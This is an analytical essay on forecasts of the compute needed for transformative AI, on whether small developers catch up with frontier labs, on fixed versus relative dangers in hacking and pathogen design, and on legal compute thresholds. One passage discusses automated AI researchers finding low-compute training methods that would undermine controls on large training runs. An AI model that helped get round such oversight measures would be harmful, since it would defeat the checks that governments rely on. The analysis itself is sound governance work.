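In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the brain to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were running. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, weighed six guesses about the compute this would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI summarised them:

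| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as one growing person | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback over seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
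| Long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing that nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the chance that every anchor was too low. Her lifetime figure is well above 10^24, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the lifetime figure little weight because it implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the computer game StarCraft, used enough compute to be transformative, which it plainly wasn't. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance before 2030.

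That date now looks too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast methods would improve. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied. She came close on spending and chip prices but expected better methods to cut the compute needed by only about 1.3-fold a year, while Alexander uses an estimate of 3-fold. Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition and said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When the analyst John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. The choice of anchors mattered much less, as Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

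The anchors are harder to check because they assume 2020 methods. If methods have improved 3-fold a year since then, GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If they have improved 10-fold a year, it is equivalent to 10^33. Both figures are well above the lifetime anchor, and AI hasn't yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, although a new technology's effects can lag behind it by years. So the anchor's 10^28 FLOP was probably too low for the kind of AI that developers build, as Cotra expected. It could still be far too high for a method that learned the way people do.

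### The direct approach

Epoch AI tried to avoid biology altogether. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much training a model would need before an expert couldn't tell its work from a person's. Let L be a language model's error and E the part of it that even a perfect model would have. The distance between them is the evidence that each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote it. If reliable detection means odds of ten to one, and a human judge needs s times as many tokens as a perfect one, then

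$$\text{tokens needed to detect the model} \approx \frac{s \ln 10}{L - E}$$

Epoch AI took s to be about 53, from a poll of its own staff. It wanted the model to hold up over roughly the length of a scientific paper, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range is about 21,000, which requires L − E to be no more than 0.006. The scaling law it used relates this to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

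$$L - E = \frac{306}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The combination that gets down to 0.006 with the least compute takes about 10^34 FLOP and over 100,000 times as much text as DeepSeek-V3's training. This estimate is extremely sensitive to the inputs: doubling the length over which the model has to fool the judge multiplies the compute by about 90, and moving from one end of Epoch AI's range to the other multiplies it by more than 10^13.

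Epoch AI called the result a soft upper bound, since somebody might find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than imitating people. It therefore lowered its estimates, which turns 10^34 into about 2 × 10^31. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029, and that forecast is still open. By the same conversion as before, Astra's training is equivalent to between 3 × 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP in 2023 terms, which is 20 to 900 times less than the lowered estimate. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would close that gap between early 2028 and mid-2029.

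AI systems developed dangerous capabilities before they were shown to imitate human experts perfectly. Mythos Preview broke the expected security of HAWK, although nobody had shown that it could write papers indistinguishable from a cryptographer's. Training on tasks with checkable answers can produce a skill with far less compute than perfect imitation would need to reach it.

Both forecasts start from current training methods and estimate how far developers would need to scale them up, so neither can show that general intelligence requires large training runs.

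### Byrnes's case for modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks general AI doesn't need much compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the method. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the lower figures and assumes about one operation per signal, which gives a total of 10^14 operations a second.

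Byrnes regards even that as generous, because copying what a machine does takes much less computing power than simulating its parts. His example is a programmer who wrote an exact emulator of a 1990 Nintendo console. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, but the emulator had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He thinks a programmer who understood how the brain learns could likewise skip most of the biology.

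Byrnes's argument about memory is weaker. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. He raised that limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed out people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes stands by his headline probabilities, but the card might be too small under the revised limit.

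*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) extended the claim to training. Byrnes expects a future method to reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. Ten H100s running at 40% of peak speed would do that much computation in two months and cost about $28,000 to rent. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could then train such a system and that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

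His reason is that the brain must contain a fairly simple general learning method, because its design has to fit in the genome, changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, and was still enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He argues that language models lack this method and make up for it with enormous amounts of data, compute and engineering. He also expects very little warning, with perhaps zero to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superhuman ability. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away.

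Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how the cortex works, so his compute figure is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen. Mythos Preview has also found a symmetry in HAWK that wasn't in anyone's writing, which counts against his claim that language models' power comes almost entirely from imitating human text and that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them. That finding doesn't affect his argument from the brain, but it makes a new method less necessary for dangerous AI, and developers have less reason to look for one if the current methods keep working.

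### The case that scale comes first

One reader, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees that methods needing much less compute probably exist but disputes the order of events. The reader expects someone to develop an inefficient version of the brain-like method first, needing perhaps a thousand times more compute than a brain. A large developer could run that version on a big cluster, combine it with language models, or train it on good human examples. The reader expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

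The reply also uses the history of Go, which Byrnes offers as a model for how quickly AI could pass human level. From the training curves of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, the reply estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. With that increase, a system that starts at 2 × 10^22 FLOP would still use less than Astra's total, but its strongest versions would need more compute than a gaming card could provide.

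If the reply is right, a developer with a lot of compute would build the first dangerous system of this kind, and everyone else could follow within a year or two. Large training runs would still give warning, but there would be much less time to act on it than at the usual rates of software progress.

Past advances give some support to both sides. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive, and that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. But researchers can notice a method's advantage in small experiments even if the method needs scale to be useful. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer already beat the older LSTM design about sixfold in runs of 10^15 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can do in 15 seconds. A university group could have seen that advantage,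 though it couldn't have predicted GPT-4.

Byrnes adds that far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones. A group that discovered a better method might first try to make it work on its own machines, rather than rebuild it to run on thousands of chips. That seems plausible for a university laboratory with no investors, but less so for a start-up that could raise billions on the result.

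### Whether a low-compute system has shown broad ability

Sceptics often say that no system trained with little compute has shown broad ability without learning from a larger one. Whether that is true depends on how much ability counts as broad. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained with about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime total for a brain, and had no stronger language model to learn from. It could write passable text on almost any subject but could not carry out a long task or write a working exploit for a modern browser.

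None of the best-documented low-compute systems is a counterexample for abilities like those. Nanochat cost $73 to train but only matches GPT-2. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models on R1's outputs, starting from models that Alibaba had already pre-trained at large scale. Evo 2 handles only genetic sequences. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes closest, since it scored about as well as Grok 4 after 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly four brain lifetimes. But that much training would still take a firm with 1,000 H100s several months. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say how well the model would have done on its own.

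There is no brain-like candidate either. In 2025 Byrnes himself called existing simulations of the cortex unimpressive toy models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that some new method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by February 2026.

This is good evidence that no publicly known method is close to training general AI with little compute. It is weaker evidence that such AI is far off, because Byrnes's theory predicts that the method will look useless until shortly before it becomes dangerous. That prediction makes the theory hard to refute, but the theory also has no successes yet to support it.

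A new method might not need to be very different, either. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) lists six landmarks in the development of today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. Four of them have come since 2010, so needing one more wouldn't imply a long wait.

### AI that looks for cheaper methods

Many AI models may soon join the search for a way to train general AI with little compute, because a model that could do AI research would run on chips that companies already own. Byrnes doubts that language models will become able to do such research and expects them to help only as other research software does.

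A new training method needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. Suppose that researchers spend a share w of a project waiting for experiments and that AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If w is one half, AI that works a hundred times faster only about doubles the pace of research. This is the basic argument that scarce compute will hold back automated research. The counterargument is that w isn't fixed, because better researchers choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before running them and stop failing ones early. If AI researchers needed only a tenth of the compute for each finding, w would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 of the original project's time. With the other half of the work still done a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about 18 times faster.

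How scarce compute is for research depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. OpenAI's chips could do twenty runs of Astra's size in a year, which would be a severe limit if new methods had to be tested at that scale. In the same time, they could do 20,000 runs that each used a brain lifetime's worth of compute, or a million of the size Byrnes expects. Limited compute would therefore slow the search for better large-scale methods much more than the search for a method that needs little compute, and a method of the second kind would do the most to undermine controls on large training runs.

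Forethought notes that improvements found only at large scale could support an argument on either side. If the best ones appear only in ever larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of them. But today's clusters are already large enough to reveal improvements that researchers could not have seen a few years ago, and nobody knows how many remain. METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up by more than training compute explains, which suggests that this limit hasn't stopped AI from helping with research so far. Anthropic's total supply of chips was growing quickly at the time, however, so the finding doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply.

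*The Closing Window* proposes that an agreement to restrain AI should restrict some research as well as training. This approach relies on only a few people being able to advance the frontier. Governments could interview those people regularly and would probably notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Automated researchers would make the approach far less effective. The paper also considers the discovery of methods that need less computing power almost impossible to reverse. A training method may fit in a thirty-page document, so it is harder for a government to track than chips are.

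## Whether small developers catch up

Cheaper training helps the developers who are ahead as well as those who are behind. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance, from a performance effect, where a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it. Anyone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier than the 2017 one.

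Both effects follow from one formula:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here i is the money spent, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. In the basic version of the model, everyone's spending stays constant and everyone has the same methods.

The largest developers also raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which extends their lead. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute could barely do better.

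Data on released models suggest that compute matters most for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of their data, to its training compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model at the end. The second figure is probably too high, because they put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least seven times Epoch AI's estimate. Compute was still the main factor when they excluded outside estimates of this kind, but their study doesn't cover reasoning models.

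### A developer a thousand times behind

Suppose a developer can afford 10^24 FLOP, about a month on 1,000 rented H100s, and never raises its budget. It starts 1,000 times behind GPT-6 Astra in compute. Assume that methods become three times as efficient each year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 37% a year, a cautious figure given the recent 49%. The developer's effective compute then grows about 4.1-fold a year (3 × 1.37).

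The largest training runs grew fivefold a year between 2020 and early 2025. That figure already includes better chips, so if the trend continues, the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 5 = 15. The developer reaches today's frontier after

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4.11} \approx 4.9 \text{ years}$$

and by then the frontier has moved on by a factor of

$$15^{4.89} \approx 560{,}000$$

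The developer can now train a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, but its disadvantage in effective compute has grown from 1,000-fold to 560,000-fold.

The 4.9 years don't depend on what the leader does. The leader's growth determines only how far ahead it is when the developer arrives.

| Assumption changed | Developer's yearly growth | Frontier's yearly growth | Years to reach today's frontier | Frontier's lead by then |
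|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 15 | 4.9 | 560,000 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 13.7 | 50 | 2.6 | 30,000 |
| Small runs gain only 1.9-fold a year from methods | 2.6 | 15 | 7.2 | 300 million |
| Largest runs grow 2.5-fold a year, with chip output | 4.1 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 19,000 |
| Leaders stop raising their spending | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1,000 |
| Largest runs stay at today's size | 4.1 | 3 | 4.9 | 210 |

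A halt in the leaders' spending would stop the gap from widening, but it might also slow the progress in methods that small developers rely on. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, suggest that growing compute may explain most of the measured progress in methods, because the largest advances bring greater gains at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows. If a halt cut progress in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the developer would take 9.6 years to reach today's frontier.

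If the leaders keep growing, the developer waits longer for each newer capability. The developer would need 8.7 years to reach what the leader achieves two years from now, a delay of 6.7 years. Each year of frontier progress adds about 11 months to the delay. Downloadable models trail the frontier by only months, and their delay has shown no such trend, but their developers don't have fixed budgets, and some train on stronger models' outputs. The developer in this example has neither advantage and doesn't download a finished model.

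### The meek-models argument

A lead of 560,000-fold in compute needn't mean a large lead in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead in ability eventually shrinks even if the lead in compute grows forever. Their "meek" models are the ones that a developer trains on a small fixed budget, $1,000 in the main example. The argument uses a published scaling law for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

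$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the rest. If the leader and the meek developer start with the same compute C₀, then after t years the difference between their losses is

$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-0.155} - 1070\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-0.155}$$

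where g_a is the yearly improvement in methods (2.8), g_h the improvement in chips (1.4), and g_i the growth in the leader's spending (about 3.6). Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference does too, although it widens first. Starting from 10^20 FLOP, about what $1,000 buys in the example, the difference peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years, the leader has about 340,000 times as much effective compute, but the difference in loss is down to 0.09. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

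The same law gives a similar result for the developer who starts 1,000 times behind GPT-6 Astra in compute. The gap between the developer's loss and the leader's shrinks from 0.13 today to 0.06 in 4.9 years, while the developer's disadvantage in compute grows 560-fold.

After five years the models are more alike but still far from interchangeable, because a difference of 0.06 is easy to detect. The paper includes a formula for how much text an ideal judge needs to be 95% sure which of two models predicts human writing better. At a difference of 0.06, the judge needs about 43 tokens, or a sentence or two.

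Gundlach and colleagues also considered cases where the leader's spending grows more slowly or stops growing after five years. The gap in loss changed little, because by then extra compute reduced loss so little. A government cap on the largest training runs would therefore do little to help small developers catch up on this measure, since they would be catching up anyway.

The evidence from real models is mixed. The best models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have quickly closed in on the best models at any price. But large companies sell cheap models too, so a low price doesn't show that a model had a small training budget. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap appeared to be constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

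They also doubt that the argument holds for newer training methods. The scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, which can teach it only a limited amount. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, may keep learning beyond that limit.

### Which measures of ability converge

In a follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the answer depends on how one measures ability. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises. They call the measure meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

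$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

In the earlier example, a is 4.1 and b is 15. Giving the leader a 1,000-fold head start as well doesn't change the limit. Measures that fail this test are called "mighty", which means some of the leader's advantage lasts.

Any measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising but can't pass the bound, so they end up approaching the same limit. An unbounded measure is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C:

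$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0$$

This second result requires that, from some point on, the slope of P against log log C either never falls or never rises.

The double logarithm is the boundary because both developers' compute grows exponentially. The log of the leader's compute grows in proportion to log 15 and the log of the small developer's in proportion to log 4.1, so the ratio of the two logs settles at about 1.9. Taking logs again turns that ratio into a difference of about 0.65, so the gap in a measure that grows exactly like log log C settles at a constant size.

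Very few unbounded measures grow more slowly than the double natural logarithm of compute. When compute rises a millionfold, from 10^27 to 10^33 FLOP, the double logarithm rises only from 4.13 to 4.33. In practice, if a measure has no ceiling and compute keeps improving it at any noticeable rate, the leader stays ahead.

The regularity condition matters if abilities arrive in jumps. A measure of ability could stay flat for long stretches and rise one step after each, with each stretch much longer than the last. Such a measure can grow more slowly than log log C overall, yet whenever the leader reaches a step first, it stays a full step ahead until the small developer reaches it too. If each step were a new way of causing harm, the average growth rate would be a poor guide to how dangerous those intervals were.

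Two measures of the same skill can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails each one independently with probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q has about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a ten-step task from 90% to 99%, and no further improvement can add more than one point. The same cut raises the length of task the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, and the next tenfold cut would do so again.

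Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. A fixed-budget developer starts level with it at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these figures:

| Spring of | Leader's horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Leader's success on a four-hour task | Fixed-budget success on the same task |
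|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 47% | 18% |
| 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 2030 | 400 hours | 9.5 hours | 98% | 68% |
| 2035 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

The gap between the leader's and the small developer's success rates on the four-hour task is widest around 2028 and has almost disappeared by 2035. But by then the leader's horizon is about 600 times as long as the small developer's, up from five times in 2026. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised. The real frontier has moved faster, reaching a horizon of 27 hours about a year before this curve does.

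The theorems also don't say how long convergence takes. For the first few years, a meek measure can look just like a mighty one.

### Fixed and relative danger

A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, because doing so takes a fixed level of play that chess programs passed long ago. The same phone would usually lose to a stronger program, because that result depends on how well the two programs play relative to each other.

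Once a model can do certain dangerous tasks reliably, being better at them adds much less harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest examples such as reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. For such tasks, the danger depends mainly on how soon many developers can reach that level, and the leader's growing advantage doesn't by itself protect against it.

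Other dangers depend on outmatching an opponent. An attacker may need to move faster than a security team, or adapt when the team responds. The theorems don't cover these contests, because the outcome depends on both sides' abilities. If the stronger side always wins, a leader could keep winning even as its lead shrinks towards zero. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be worth a great deal.

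When danger depends on how capable a model is relative to others, a responsible developer with a large lead can protect people, but the lead is also a danger if the developer misuses it or loses control of its model.

### Hacking

Hacking can be either kind. The skill needed to hack a clinic that runs old software with a known flaw stays the same until somebody installs the fix. But if a software company has already searched its code with a stronger model, an attacker has to find something that model missed.

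Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly tested the second case. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations in the programme with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the Glasswing group's disclosures of software flaws more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

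Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the group's disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points after the launch. Most of the fall came from "zero-days", flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor disclosed them. Mosk reads this as a sign that Mythos Preview was finding flaws before attackers did.

The number of exploited flaws did not change, though. If disclosures more than double and that number stays the same, the exploited share must fall by over half. The study is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes. For most of the period, attackers had no model as good as Mythos Preview, so the study can't show what happens when both attackers and defenders have one.

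Organisations outside the programme may have gained a little. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with Mythos Preview without having access to it. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing group's software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

That doesn't help an organisation that can't install fixes quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to poorly funded bodies with old systems, which can't use AI defences themselves but face attackers who have AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, and that there is no standard way to check AI tools yet. Attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails. The report leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy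 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an early expert poll that leaned towards attackers, at least in the short term.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models when a head start for selected defenders works. They have to put their protection in place before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the developer releases its own to the public. Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and both times follow an exponential distribution. If the public release comes after τ years, the chance that a defender finishes in time is

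$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Zhipu took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview. If attackers also need four months on average, and the public release follows after six months, a defender who needs two months on average has a 66% chance of finishing in time. One who needs a year on average has a 22% chance. A company that can update its own servers overnight might be in the first group, and a hospital with old equipment is more likely to be in the second.

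Commey shows that withholding a model can also leave attackers with the capability for longer than ordinary defenders while the restriction lasts, if attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline scenario, attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take about 17, but these values are illustrative, not measured. Restriction can still be the better choice because it also keeps the capability from many would-be attackers who have no other way to get it.

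Large defenders can also use more computing power to search for flaws. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores on hacking exercises were still rising at the largest amounts of computing tested for running the models, while scores on a health benchmark had levelled off. A company with many chips can therefore search its code more thoroughly than a small group can, even if both have the same model. The company needs that advantage because it has to find nearly every serious flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one.

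Stronger models should therefore help most where defenders control the software, can update it quickly and have a model well ahead of the attacker's. Pilz and colleagues expect defenders to have the largest lead over individuals and a smaller one over states, which can train models close to the frontier. They also point out that some defensive systems would need permission to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for a person, which creates new risks.

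### Pathogen design

Designing a pathogen is closer to a fixed danger, because human immune systems don't improve each year as software can. A design that would cause a deadly outbreak today would probably still cause one in five years. If a model good enough to produce such a design needs GPT-6 Astra's effective compute, the fixed-budget developer in the earlier example could train one in about 4.9 years, or 2.6 if methods improve tenfold a year. The design would be just as deadly despite the leader's 30,000-fold or 560,000-fold advantage at that point.

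A stronger model could help develop a treatment, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Testing, making and delivering a cure also takes time, which a better model can only partly reduce, while a software company can send a fix to every connected customer within hours.

However, someone with a capable model still has to make the pathogen, and few novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could complete the laboratory work even with a language model's help. Practical skill, equipment and materials don't get cheaper as fast as model training does. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would work even if the knowledge were widely available.

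Where suppliers screen DNA orders, part of the danger also depends on how the attacker's model compares with the supplier's. Somebody who orders a dangerous sequence has to disguise it well enough to pass the supplier's checks, and a supplier with a stronger model may be better at recognising the disguise. This works only if every supplier screens its orders, because a buyer needs just one that doesn't. Screening also can't stop somebody who can make the DNA without ordering it.

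For dangers like this, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of a capability before anyone has shown that it exists. If defence is too weak, the main benefit of a lead in AI is more time to put physical controls in place.

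## Legal thresholds that separate frontier models from the rest

Several laws apply special rules to AI models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Such a threshold works only if dangerous models need more compute than that and ordinary models need less. Legislators who write the number into law are relying on this to stay true until someone amends the law.

### The thresholds in existing law

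The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

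President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests if training a model took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, the DNA model, used about 22 times the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's statute, in the copy hosted by Counsel Stack, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

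New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold but also required that a model had cost over $100 million in compute. That version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

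### How many models exceed each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). When they wrote in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

They started with the total compute that the world would use for AI. One analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which they admit is subjective, and got 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. To divide it among models of different sizes, they used a pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. If M is the year's largest run, the share of training compute that goes to runs of size m or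 smaller is about

$$\left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^{k}, \qquad k \text{ between } 0.9 \text{ and } 1.1$$

With k at 1, runs within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and runs between a hundredth and a tenth of its size get 9%. The smaller runs share a tenth as much compute, but each needs only about a tenth as much, so there are about as many of them. The same holds for each further tenfold step down. The number of new models above a threshold T in one year is therefore roughly

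$$n \times \log_{10}\frac{M}{T}$$

where n is the number within a factor of ten of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's median for n is 14 to 16 a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, about 30 new models a year exceed 10^25. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year, the figure rises to about 40 the next year and 50 the year after. A threshold that moved with the largest run, at a tenth of its size, would cover about 15 new models every year.

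Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its less ambitious scenario gave 10 models and its more ambitious one gave 80.

Both forecasts are hard to check because developers have become so secretive. Public estimates put at least four models above 10^26 FLOP: GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of Anthropic's and Google's models are probably as large, but outsiders don't know how many. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. This fits Kumar and Manning's forecast.

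Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable enough for the list. The undercount at 10^25 FLOP will get worse as the frontier moves further beyond that level. On the other hand, some of the models in the forecast will be available only in China, where European and American rules don't apply.

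### Who ends up above a fixed threshold

Under the same assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million to rent at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford that. If chips improve 49% a year and its budget stays the same, the firm that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days will cross the European threshold in about three years and reach 10^26 operations in just under nine.

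Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure. As of April, the Commission had not committed to doing so, although its rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable in August.

The same argument arose in the United States in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser. Sacks thought some of the ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

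He is right about start-ups that train large models from scratch, but most start-ups rent a model or fine-tune one. Fine-tuning may take less than a millionth of the threshold compute. Whether the law covers start-ups that fine-tune depends on how it treats modified models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A law without such a rule could treat every firm that fine-tunes a large downloaded model as a frontier developer.

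Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. It would let the government block a model that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. He called it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, even though that bill's compute threshold is ten times higher. Anthropic promised changes within days, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

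### What a higher threshold misses

Raising the threshold would exempt start-ups, but some very capable models already fall below the current one. DeepSeek-V3.2, which nearly matched Grok 4, and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, each used less than 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate them, but California's definition has no such exception.

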